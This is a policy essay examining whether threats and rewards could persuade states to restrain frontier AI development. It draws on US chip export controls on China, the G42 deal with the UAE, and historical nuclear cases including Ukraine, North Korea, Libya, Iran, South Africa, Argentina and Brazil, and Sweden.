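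Distillation also weakens the chip controls, because developers who can copy some of a rival's capabilities need less compute of their own (Deccan Chronicle, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, 2026). More efficient designs also reduce the need for compute. While GLM-5.5 was late, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, by the company's account, performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion.

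Chip rental prices have fallen only a little so far. The Business Times reports that an hour on Nvidia's B300 chip cost $7.72 at the end of October and $7.19 in November, a fall of 7 per cent, as Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones. If Chinese demand disappears, the American projects that China is racing against may get slightly cheaper compute.

The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI by months, perhaps more if the November rule holds. The average seven-month gap between Chinese and American models can't confirm this estimate, because nobody can observe how large the gap would have been without controls. None of the Chinese developers has abandoned frontier work in response.

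### China's drive for self-sufficiency

Critics say the controls made Beijing more determined. CEPA's *Chip Export Controls Don’t Work* argues that they sped up Chinese chip innovation, hurt American exporters and left the United States open to retaliation over minerals. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* is more cautious. It finds that the controls have limited China's access to equipment for advanced chips, but also that China has invested more in making its own and that American companies have lost some of the sales that pay for their research.

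China wanted its own chip industry well before 2022. The government created a national chip investment fund in 2014 and set ambitious targets for domestic production in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. In 2024 it raised another 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the fund, roughly as much as the first two rounds combined. Some of that increase would surely have come anyway.

The larger change may have been among Chinese companies. Before the controls, a developer in Beijing had little reason to buy from Huawei, because Nvidia's chips were better and the developer's engineers already knew how to program them. The controls gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win.

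Huawei still cannot supply enough AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 that year, and the company remains far behind Nvidia in total computing power. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn 2026) points out that Huawei's replacements have since entered mass production and that a leading Chinese laboratory has launched frontier models on Chinese chips. But running a finished model on such chips is easier than training one, so China is less independent of US chips than these launches suggest.

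Beijing's treatment of the H200 is stronger evidence of its resolve. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes a dispute inside China. The leading AI companies want the chips, especially for work that Chinese chips can't do. Security officials would accept them only for a short time, until domestic supplies improve. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) argues that repeated controls have taught Chinese companies how abruptly Washington can cut them off.

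The trust lost over four years of withholding chips may have weakened the best reward Washington had to offer in any later bargain. Suppose Chinese leaders value a steady supply of American chips at 30 points. If they thought in 2021 that the supply had an 80 per cent chance of lasting, an offer of chips was worth 24 points to them. If they now think the chance is 30 per cent, the same offer is worth 9.

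Medeiros and Polk (2025) find that American actions also prompted China to develop similar ways of using its trade and technology as weapons. China seems to have learned quickly, since its rare-earth restrictions in 2025 got Washington to lift a control within weeks.

### G42's bargain

The United Arab Emirates accepted a kind of conditional offer that Washington never made to China. G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi, but its work is a state project because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. By 2023 G42 was using Huawei equipment and had invested in Chinese technology companies. American officials feared that G42 would pass American technology to China, and that year Washington began to require licences for sales of the best AI chips to the UAE.

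G42 chose the American side. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. By February 2024 its investment fund had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. That April Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud and to follow security rules about who could use the technology. The two companies had worked out those rules with the American and Emirati governments.

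The reward took time. Microsoft obtained licences for some chips in its own Emirati data centres, and in May 2025 Trump announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Washington did not approve sales to G42 itself until November 2025, nearly two years after Peng's announcement. The approval covered the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

Washington did not ask G42 to stop training models, and G42 continued to do so. In September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on an open-weight model from Alibaba. The UAE's telephone companies kept working with Huawei on their 5G networks. The bargain changed where the project got its chips, cloud services and investment, but the project still grew.

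G42's choice was easy in some ways. It gave up equipment that it could replace with something better, and it gained access to chips that China could not supply in comparable numbers. The demand was also clear, and American officials could check whether Huawei servers had been removed more easily than they could check what a model was learning. A demand to give up frontier training would have removed G42's main reason for wanting the chips.

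The Biden administration tried to extend this kind of bargain to other countries. In October 2024 it offered approved data centres faster access to chips if their operators provided details of their customers and security and the host government promised to keep the technology safe (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). In January 2025 it issued a worldwide rule promising advanced models and chips to countries that accepted certain security terms, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration never enforced that rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. Both schemes' conditions were meant to protect American technology from theft and misuse.

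Washington could add a limit on training to G42's next chip licence. It sends the chips in batches, so it could withhold later batches if the company broke the limit. But chips already delivered would keep working, and with each new batch G42 would give up more by accepting the limit.

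## Rewards for restraint, and whether the promises are kept

G42 gave up its Chinese equipment nearly two years before Washington let it buy American chips. Governments that gave up nuclear work have sometimes waited longer for their reward, and some lost it later.

A reward gives a state more reason to stop a project, but it can also work indirectly. *Nuclear Bargaining* (Reardon, 2010) argues that it strengthens the people inside a government who already favour a deal. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics) suggests that a reward also signals peaceful intent. A state that commits to helping with another's nuclear power stations probably doesn't mean to attack it, so the other state has less need of a bomb.

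Some rewards are too small, like the American aid that Pakistan's ruler called peanuts. Others arrive so late that the government that stopped its programme loses patience. A generous reward can also tempt other governments to start programmes in order to be paid to stop. In an earlier presentation, *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, Petrovics replies that the most effective rewards, nuclear cooperation and diplomatic recognition, are open to any state that keeps to the NPT, so a government gains nothing by misbehaving first. That is true of ordinary cooperation, but in 1994 North Korea obtained the promise of two reactors on an interest-free loan, which nobody was offering to members that kept to the treaty.

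The giver can also take the reward back. In the earlier worked example, the dependent state stops for a reward of 30 if it sees a 5 per cent chance that a rival will continue and an 80 per cent chance that it will get the reward. If the chance of getting the reward falls to 50 per cent, the reward must be more than 46 before the state will stop.

### Do rewards work better than threats?

Most researchers who have compared sanctions and rewards favour rewards, or a mixture of both. In *Sanctions alone may not stop nuclear proliferation*, Bekaj (2025) puts the success rate of nuclear sanctions on their own at 20 to 30 per cent and recommends pairing them with inducements.

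Rupal Mehta, a political scientist at the University of Nebraska, collected data on all nuclear weapons activity from 1945 to 2007 for her 2014 dissertation, *Deproliferation Dynamics*. Nearly three times as many states had given up a weapons programme as had kept one. States that received political and military rewards were more likely to give up their programmes, while sanctions and military force may have made this less likely. Part of this difference is probably a selection effect, because in Mehta's own model, governments that don't want the bomb very much tend to accept rewards, while other states threaten governments that want it badly.

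Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* (2020) argues that negotiators need both rewards and punishments, backed by the possibility of military force. A review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* notes that she records sanctions only as present or absent, so measures against a few individuals count as much as cutting a whole industry off from world trade. The reviewer also wishes she had examined whether American threats drove some states to want nuclear weapons in the first place.

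Reardon studied North Korea, South Korea and Libya closely and found that inducements worked in all three. Sanctions worked only on South Korea, an American ally, while threats and sanctions led the other two, both adversaries, to escalate. He counts North Korea as a success because of the concessions it made up to 1994, although it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Petrovics covers 1945 to 2012 and measures smaller changes. For each year, the data show whether a state with a weapons programme expanded or cut back its enrichment and reprocessing plants after facing any of ten policies. States with a nuclear cooperation agreement cut back in 12 per cent of years, and those without one in 5 per cent. The gap was similar for limited defence agreements, at 14 per cent against 6. Foreign aid went with slightly fewer cutbacks, perhaps because giving aid doesn't commit the donor to anything in the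 future. Military threats seemed to backfire, since states expanded their plants after 23 per cent of years with a threat and 14 per cent of years without one.

These results are less solid than they look. Only 26 of the yearly observations involved a military threat, so the apparent backfire from threats amounts to about two extra expansions. When Petrovics accounts for other policies and changes over time, nuclear sanctions have no clear effect. Cooperation agreements still multiply the odds of a cutback by about 1.8, but being the target in a military dispute multiplies those odds by 2.8 and the odds of an expansion by 1.9.

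A bigger problem is that the sample seems to include the NPT's five nuclear-armed members. Petrovics's appendix lists only 45 years of cutbacks by other states, but the main comparison contains 77, so at least 32 must come from the five. France or the United States can close an old plant without having been persuaded to give up nuclear weapons. In the earlier presentation, which left the five out, cooperation agreements multiplied the odds of a cutback by 6.4 but also the odds of an expansion by 5.4, which makes the agreements look much less safe.

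The three researchers disagree most about threats. Mehta thinks the possibility of force helps bring about a deal, while Reardon thinks threatening an adversary usually makes things worse. Military rewards help in Mehta's data, but Petrovics's presentation finds no clear effect from alliances.

The wider dispute is partly about what counts as a reward. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) classes lifting sanctions as an assurance, and so counts the 2015 Iran deal mainly as a success for coercion. Mehta credits inducements and President Hassan Rouhani's election in 2013. Pauly answers that the main inducement, letting Iran keep some enrichment, had been available for years, and that secret talks in Oman began the year before Rouhani won.

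### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Moscow kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine could not have used the warheads immediately, though its engineers might eventually have found a way.

In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling. Russia supplied fuel for Ukrainian power stations in return, and the United States paid much of the cost of destroying missiles and silos. That December, in the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The last warheads left in June 1996.

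Ukraine received the fuel and the money, but Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders in 2014 by seizing Crimea and again in 2022 by invading the rest of the country. The memorandum did not oblige the United States or Britain to defend Ukraine. They had promised only to consult, and to go to the Security Council if someone used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. They later sent large quantities of weapons, but no troops to fight.

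Ukraine may have been right to accept. In 1994 its economy was collapsing, and both Washington and Moscow were pressing it to disarm. If it had refused, it might have been isolated and left with weapons it could neither launch nor easily maintain. But within two and a half years it gave up weapons it could not get back, in return for a promise that Russia could break at any time.

### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

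North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, after inspectors had found gaps in its account of its plutonium. It suspended the decision that June. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994 it froze its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, stopped building two larger reactors and let inspectors monitor the freeze. The United States promised to arrange two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The United States also promised to move towards normal relations.

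The following month Republicans, many of whom opposed the deal, won control of Congress. The oil often came late, Washington lifted few sanctions before 2000, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea was getting enrichment technology from Pakistan. American officials confronted North Korea about this in October 2002, and the oil shipments soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

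The plants at Yongbyon stayed idle for eight years, and the two larger reactors, which could have made plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, never ran. The deal slowed the programme rather well. It is harder to say whether prompt rewards would have ended it. North Korea's work on enrichment suggests that it was keeping open the option of building a bomb, and the delays in delivering the rewards gave it a reason to do so.

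### Libya, 2003 to 2011

By the 1990s Libya was under sanctions from both the United Nations and the United States. The UN would suspend its sanctions if Libya handed over two men suspected of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988. The United States would keep its own until Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Libya surrendered the suspects in April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions.

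Secret talks about Libya's weapons programmes began in March 2003. That October American and British agents took centrifuge parts off a ship bound for Libya. They told the Libyans privately instead of announcing the seizure, and the Libyan leader's son said this convinced his father that they were acting in good faith. In December Libya said it would give up both programmes, and by September 2004 the equipment it had bought on the nuclear black market had left the country. The United States lifted most of its sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006. The next month Britain and Libya signed a joint letter promising not to use force against each other.

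Libya did not have much to give up. It had paid for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, but in 2002 only nine were working, in a single group.

People still disagree about why Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, agreed to give up its weapons programme. Vice President Dick Cheney and others credited the American invasion of Iraq. The timing partly supports this, because Libya offered to discuss its weapons early in 2003, as the invasion approached. But Libyan officials had tried to trade the programme away before the UN imposed sanctions in 1992, and they had been in secret talks with Washington and London since 1999.

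Fear by itself also seems to have made Qaddafi keep the programme. After the attacks of September 2001 he took American threats more seriously, and within months he paid between $100 million and $200 million for the centrifuge plant. The deal was almost complete when American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein in December 2003, and Qaddafi then tried to postpone his announcement. He went ahead after Tony Blair, the British prime minister, reassured him by telephone.

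Reardon gives most of the credit to inducements. Pauly thinks the threats mattered but could not work until Qaddafi believed he would be safe if he complied. Pauly's explanation fits the order of events best, though the invasion may well have sped up Qaddafi's decision.

In March 2011 the United States, Britain and other countries began bombing Qaddafi's forces during a civil war, and that October rebels killed him. Pauly examined memoirs by several participants in the White House debate over whether to intervene, and the memoirs suggest that the 2003 bargain had almost no influence on the debate. Barack Obama recalls only that a few younger staff worried that countries like Iran might decide they needed nuclear weapons. North Korea's foreign ministry, however, said that the Americans had disarmed Libya in order to attack it.

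### Iran, 2015 to 2018

Under the July 2015 deal, Iran kept a limited enrichment programme. It removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped nearly all its enriched uranium abroad, disabled a reactor that could have made plutonium and accepted much closer inspection. In January 2016, the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted most of their nuclear sanctions.

Davenport (2025), in *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, says that lifting sanctions did not by itself bring Iran the economic benefits it expected. Other American sanctions remained, and many foreign banks were afraid of breaking them. Two contributors to the book Davenport reviews suggest adding inducements such as investment guarantees.

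In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal, although Iran was complying, and reimposed sanctions. Iran kept to the deal's limits for about a year and then exceeded them step by step. It eventually enriched uranium to 60 per cent, above the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent.

Pauly treats the return of sanctions as a rough experiment. When Iran made concessions between 2013 and 2015, its oil exports had fallen to just over a million barrels a day. They fell to that level again in 2018 and were below half a million in 2020, but this time Iran conceded nothing. Pauly argues that Iran no longer expected concessions to bring relief. But Washington was also asking for more. Its twelve demands covered missiles and Iran's regional allies as well as nuclear work, and Iran might have refused them even from a government it trusted.

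### Does anyone still believe American promises?

The United States helped overthrow Muammar Gaddafi after he had disarmed, and in 2018 it abandoned its nuclear deal with Iran while Iran was complying. Davenport thinks the withdrawal made it harder to believe that Washington will lift sanctions and not reimpose them. When the Biden administration tried to revive the deal in 2021, negotiators settled most of the technical questions, but Iran wanted a written commitment that no later president could leave the deal. A senior American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make". The talks failed, and the later American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites must have deepened the distrust.

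Pauly replies that a government needs only enough confidence in a promise to prefer the risk of complying to the punishment it already faces. Iran's supreme leader complained about America's habit of breaking its commitments, but Iran still reached an interim agreement two years after Qaddafi's death because the sanctions were hurting. Ukraine also signed when its alternative looked worse.

Pauly adds that the state making the promise can improve its reputation. It can tie each punishment to a single demand, as with Libya, so that meeting one demand brings some relief. It can keep people who might wreck the deal out of the talks. It can also reveal what it already knows, so that the other side doesn't have to fear that a confession will bring new demands.

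Pauly seems right that breaking a promise to one country doesn't ruin a government's credibility with all others. Iran agreed to the 2015 nuclear deal despite what had happened to Libya. But when the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, it broke a promise to Iran itself, and three years later the Biden administration could not overcome the resulting distrust.

Washington has repeatedly changed the rules on which chips Chinese companies may buy, so China, somewhat like Iran, has dealt with changing US terms firsthand.

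### What could a government offer for restraint in AI?

Chips are the most obvious reward. Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), discusses a US-led partnership that would provide chips or trained models to participating countries. Delivering the chips in batches, as with G42, would keep either side from giving far more than the other at any point. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) summarises a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues that would tie the reward to trade. An international body would certify countries that meet agreed standards, and certified countries would restrict their trade in AI products with the rest.

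*Access to advanced models* would let a country use frontier AI without building it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) says that the United States could propose something like Atoms for Peace, its 1950s programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Countries that joined would commit to developing AI safely and keeping high-risk models from non-members. But if access is over the internet, the supplier can cut it off immediately. A copy of the model in a jointly guarded data centre in the recipient country would be harder to withdraw. Access is also less valuable while open-weight models are so close behind the best closed ones.

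*A share of the money* could come as cash, tax revenue, shares in AI companies or a global development fund. Dennis and colleagues suggest that it could reduce the incentive to race by making losing less harmful. In the worked example, it would reduce L, the extra loss from stopping alone. With the other numbers unchanged, the dependent state would stop if L fell from 60 to below 40. For the great power, L would have to fall from 100 to below 8, and no plausible payment would make up for that much lost security. Shares handed over at the start are a better promise than a percentage of future profits, especially if an independent trustee holds them.

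The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose includes security guarantees. For an American ally, the guarantee could be a ratified treaty backed by troops on its territory, which is much more than Ukraine received. Nobody can protect China or the United States in that way. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might share some benefits with rivals to reassure them that it will respect their basic economic and security interests. The rivals would have to trust the state they fear, and little would stop it from going back on its promise.

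Offering *a voice in the rules* takes little money but means giving up some control. Dennis and colleagues want poorer countries to have a say in how others govern AI, and suggest the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as one possible forum for discussing shared benefits. Rendall and colleagues would begin by bringing Chinese experts into existing forums on AI safety. The offer is a real concession if it includes a vote that can block decisions, since a country that only attends meetings is easy to ignore.

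A harder case is an agreement that leaves one party in charge of AI development while the others hold back. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question what the others could do if that party broke its word. One answer is to give them some physical control over its AI hardware. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes proposals in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Ukraine had no comparable leverage after it gave up its warheads. But a country could also withhold its key to extort concessions on something else. If the keys controlled existing AI services as well as new training, it could shut down hospitals and banks that relied on those services. A government might reasonably refuse to give a rival that power.

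### Rewards that make AI more capable

Many of the most attractive rewards, like chips, are also what a government would need to restart its project. A country that receives a model's weights can adapt them, and one with only online access can still copy some of the model's abilities by distillation. The benefits may let the country hire more engineers and pay for more power stations, making it better able to break the agreement in the third year than in the first.

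Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing technology can intensify a race. A country far behind may not try to compete, but shared technology could bring it close enough to the leader that it decides it has a chance. They suggest checking that recipients develop AI safely.

Rewards for restraint could include what AI produces rather than AI itself. New medicines, better crops and cheaper energy would benefit a country without bringing it much closer to the frontier of AI. Money would too, although the country could spend it on chips if it found a willing seller. Countries that want their own AI industry, such as the United Arab Emirates, may see these offers as a poor substitute.

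Methods for keeping AI systems under control may be the best thing for rivals to share. Rendall and colleagues argue that every developer has an incentive to spread these methods, since a system that escapes control in one country could endanger all the others. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States shared information about permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The comparison is imperfect because a developer that can control its AI better may feel safe building a stronger one, while a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful.

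## States that stopped for reasons of their own

Governments sometimes end a weapons programme because their own politics or security have changed, and foreign diplomats then take some of the credit. The political scientists Etel Solingen and Jacques Hymans both argue that outside pressure explains less than it seems to. If they are right, the record of threats and rewards overstates what diplomacy could do about a frontier AI project, unless diplomats can also affect the country's domestic politics.

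### Trade and national pride

*The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (Solingen, 1994) begins with countries such as South Korea, Taiwan and Egypt, several of which changed their nuclear policies over a period of about 30 years. The dangers these countries faced hardly changed in that time, and the superpowers pressed them throughout not to build nuclear weapons, so neither the dangers nor the pressure can explain why the policies changed.

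Her explanation is the coalition of interests that keeps a government in power. Exporters, large banks and finance ministries need foreign markets, loans and technology, which a suspicious nuclear programme puts at risk. Closing the programme also weakens their opponents at home, because it is usually an expensive state enterprise run by the officials and officers who resist market reform. Firms that compete with imports, state employees and nationalist politicians have less to lose from isolation, and they can present the bomb as proof of self-reliance.

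Solingen therefore predicts that a country will give up its nuclear ambitions when a coalition that favours opening the economy takes power, and faster if that coalition is strong. She finds that no country that had considered building a bomb joined a nuclear-weapon-free zone under a nationalist coalition. Democracy seems to matter less. Democratic governments in India and Pakistan failed to agree on nuclear restraint, while the military rulers of Argentina and Brazil began to cooperate.

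Hymans, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), looks at leaders instead. He thinks few of them want nuclear weapons, because the decision is so momentous and its results so uncertain. The exceptions are "oppositional nationalists", who see another country as their nation's natural enemy and their own nation as at least its equal. The resulting fear and pride make the bomb feel necessary to them. Hymans predicts that such a leader will seek it even if it requires great sacrifice, and that most other leaders will hold back without much persuasion.

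He doubts that the NPT and its inspections deserve the credit for the small number of nuclear-armed states. American officials in the 1960s expected 15 to 25 such states by the end of the 1970s. He thinks the treaty began to affect governments' decisions in the mid-1970s, but even before then, far more countries could build a bomb than had built one.

Potter and Mukhatzhanova (2008), in *Divining Nuclear Intentions*, admire both theories but find that Solingen and Hymans tend to read too much into their evidence. Miller offers another explanation for what interests Hymans, which is why so few of the states that could build nuclear weapons try to. Miller finds that countries with nuclear power stations have not been significantly more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons, and he thinks their exposure to monitoring and sanctions is part of the reason. A leader who seems uninterested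 in the bomb may have already taken that exposure into account.

Solingen's theory is also closer to Miller's than it first appears. Her exporters worry about a nuclear programme largely because other governments punish one by restricting trade and technology. In *Author's Response*, Solingen accepts that American pressure on Taiwan was considerable, but argues that Taiwan gave in when other governments did not because its rulers had staked their political survival on export-led growth. Miller would say that Taiwan gave in because it depended on American trade. A government that opens its economy becomes more dependent on trade, so much of the same evidence fits both accounts.

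### South Africa

South Africa's prime minister, John Vorster, approved work on a nuclear deterrent in 1974. His government feared Soviet influence in southern Africa, and feared it more after Cuban troops arrived in Angola the next year. The United States soon stopped supplying fuel for a South African research reactor and refused to refund what South Africa had paid. In August 1977, after Soviet satellites photographed a test site in the Kalahari Desert, the American ambassador threatened serious consequences, and South Africa promised not to test.

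The pressure stopped the test but not the programme. In *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, his chapter on South Africa, Pauly argues that the country's leaders believed the threats but expected the world to keep punishing them for apartheid whatever they did about the bomb. Andre Buys, who later chaired a working group on nuclear strategy, recalled the reasoning: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." South Africa finished its first device in 1979 and eventually had six. In September 1985, while sanctions were hurting the economy, ministers reviewed the programme and decided to keep it.

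F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and ordered the dismantling of the weapons that November. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, but de Klerk did not reveal the arsenal until March 1993. In *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993), he said the bombs had become superfluous and an obstacle to better foreign relations, and pointed to the agreement to withdraw 50,000 Cuban troops from Angola and the end of the Cold War. According to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*, he denied worrying about leaving the weapons to a black-led government, but Pauly thinks this fear was one of the main reasons for dismantling them.

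For *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, Liberman (2001) interviewed dozens of people involved in South Africa's nuclear policy. He finds some support for explanations based on security, the nuclear bureaucracy and international pressure, but the case can't be used to choose between them because their predictions overlap.

Solingen's theory fits de Klerk, who wanted to restore trade and foreign lending. Hymans's theory fits his predecessor, P. W. Botha, less well, because Botha doesn't seem to have thought South Africa could stand alone. He said of the bomb, "Once we set this thing off, the Yanks will come running," and planned to use it to frighten the United States into helping South Africa in a crisis.

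Diplomacy about nuclear weapons deserves perhaps a tenth of the credit for South Africa's disarmament. Outside pressure of all kinds deserves maybe a third, because de Klerk wanted to end the isolation that sanctions had helped to create. But most of those sanctions were aimed at apartheid, and he had to give way on both apartheid and the bomb before they ended. He told his cabinet in December 1989 that South Africa could hold out for another ten or fifteen years, so he was not yet desperate. These shares, like those for the other cases below, are only judgements.

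### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil were rivals under military rule. Both were developing nuclear technology that could have led to a bomb, and both refused to join the NPT. By the end of 1991 they had renounced nuclear weapons and set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites.

Historians used to describe this as the end of a nuclear arms race. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concluded instead that the two countries' political rivalry had never become a nuclear one. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, finds that some Brazilian officers wanted to keep the option of a bomb but never prevailed. The navy won control of the nuclear programme and argued against weapons because it wanted reactors for submarines.

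The United States unintentionally helped bring Argentina and Brazil together. Americas Quarterly (2015) traces their nuclear cooperation largely to President Carter's policies. His administration tried to stop West Germany from selling Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology, and restricted nuclear exports to Argentina. Both governments resented this, and in 1980 their military presidents signed a nuclear cooperation agreement.

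The inspections grew out of later decisions by two civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil. Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* describes their warm relationship and their 1985 commitment to peaceful nuclear technology. They chose to trust each other despite reasons for suspicion. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* recounts that Argentina had announced that it could enrich uranium, and that Brazil's deep shafts at Cachimbo, which looked like a nuclear test site, became public knowledge.

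Solingen emphasises the next stage, when Carlos Menem in Argentina and Fernando Collor in Brazil opened their economies. In November 1990 the two countries explicitly renounced nuclear weapons for the first time. Menem's planning director wanted to privatise the nuclear industry, which the Argentine navy had controlled for more than 35 years. Solingen's theory explains the renunciation well, but it doesn't explain as well why Sarney moved closer to Argentina in 1985 while pursuing nationalist economic policies. If the two countries' leaders never saw each other as mortal enemies, Hymans's theory better explains why neither country built a bomb.

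Outside diplomacy accounts for perhaps a quarter of the result. Export restrictions slowed both programmes, and the hope of foreign investment and technology encouraged the agreement of 1990. But some of diplomacy's effect was unintended, since the two governments first cooperated partly to resist Washington.

### Sweden

Sweden came closer to deciding to build nuclear weapons than its later reputation suggests. Its military research institute began studying them in 1945, and in 1954 the supreme commander of its armed forces argued publicly for acquiring them. Sweden had its own uranium and planned heavy-water reactors, which could have supplied both electricity and plutonium. Prime Minister Tage Erlander was at first inclined to agree with the generals.

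The strongest opposition to a Swedish bomb came from within the governing Social Democratic party, especially its women's federation. To keep the party together, the government put off the decision and paid only for research it could describe as protection against nuclear attack. The delay helped the opponents. In 1957, 40 per cent of Swedes favoured a bomb and 36 per cent opposed it. By 1965, only 17 per cent were in favour and 69 per cent were against. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968.

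Anderson and colleagues count Sweden among the allies that Washington coerced or persuaded to give up nuclear weapons, although Sweden was officially neutral. American influence was mostly indirect. The United States offered cheap enriched fuel and reactor technology on condition that Sweden use them peacefully, which made Sweden's own reactors look expensive. In 1960 American policymakers also secretly decided to be ready to help Sweden against a Soviet attack. Swedish officers had close enough contacts with NATO to expect such help, so a Swedish bomb seemed less necessary.

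Neither theory explains the timing very well. Sweden depended on exports both when its leaders were considering the bomb and when they gave it up, and Erlander was prime minister throughout. Hymans could reply that a leader without fierce nationalism was always likely to hesitate. The United States probably deserves between a third and a half of the credit, more than in the other two cases, because its offers helped Swedish opponents of the bomb win an argument they had already begun.

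### Who wants restraint in the United States?

Governments that depend on trade seem likely to show less restraint over AI, the opposite of what the same two theories would predict. South Korean exporters could prosper without a bomb, but Nvidia, the cloud companies and their investors make much of their money from frontier AI. Many of the Americans who want to slow it down are people Solingen would expect in an inward-looking coalition, such as workers who fear for their jobs and residents who don't want a data centre in their town. Trade would encourage restraint only if other countries made restraint a condition of access to their markets.

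American public opinion favours caution. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 per cent of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. A Future of Life Institute poll published that October found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proved safe, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for that position, but the Gallup survey also found support for caution. These answers don't show how much respondents would give up for safety, or whether the issue would change their vote.

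Congress has been more willing to protect existing rules than to write new ones. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers too restrictive.

The AI industry has tried to keep new limits out of federal law. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped launch a campaign group with more than $100 million. But in the November 2026 elections, the industry's groups did poorly and groups campaigning for AI safety did well. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. AI probably decided few races, though, and Trump can veto a law until January 2029.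 A law about chatbots or electricity bills would do little to limit frontier training.

Fear of losing to China may be the largest obstacle. In May 2025 an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. The great power in the earlier worked example had the same problem. Americans who want restraint for domestic reasons would therefore be more likely to win if China were visibly restraining itself.

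### China's reasons for caution

The Chinese Communist Party has its own reason to worry about AI, because it doesn't tolerate powerful organisations or technologies outside its control. Chinese regulators already require public chatbots to follow the Party's line, and in December 2025 they proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor AI, warn of its risks and respond to emergencies. The Party might therefore take the danger of an uncontrollable AI seriously, but it might also conclude that it needs the most capable AI to keep control of the population.

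China's economic targets give it a reason not to limit AI. In August 2025 the government announced a plan for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and the five-year plan approved in March 2026 also relies on AI for growth. Local officials who want promotion will try to meet such targets. But the plans mostly require wide use of AI, and existing models could meet much of that requirement, so China could accept a limit on training more easily than a limit on use.

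Some Chinese scientists already argue for restraint. In July 2025 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, joined Geoffrey Hinton and others in Shanghai in calling for international red lines that governments could verify. That September a Chinese AI safety framework added a principle on preventing loss of control. Outsiders can't easily tell how much these ideas influence Xi. The framework is voluntary, and Chinese developers have kept building frontier models.

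### Helping the side that wants restraint

Foreign governments can give supporters of restraint a stronger argument. In September 1988, a year before de Klerk took office, officials in South Africa's foreign ministry wrote that the nuclear deterrent had only brought more pressure and condemnation, and recommended joining the NPT. Sanctions had strengthened their case without persuading the government as a whole, but de Klerk used a similar argument the following year.

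Outside pressure can also discredit people who seem to be working for foreigners. In 1954 an interim Brazilian president, João Café Filho, dismissed the admiral who had tried to buy enrichment equipment from West Germany and gave the United States control of uranium research and extraction for two years. The concession left Brazilian nationalists with a grievance. Café Filho's successor, Juscelino Kubitschek, set up a parliamentary inquiry into "improper" American influence, and it recommended that Brazil develop independent nuclear capabilities.

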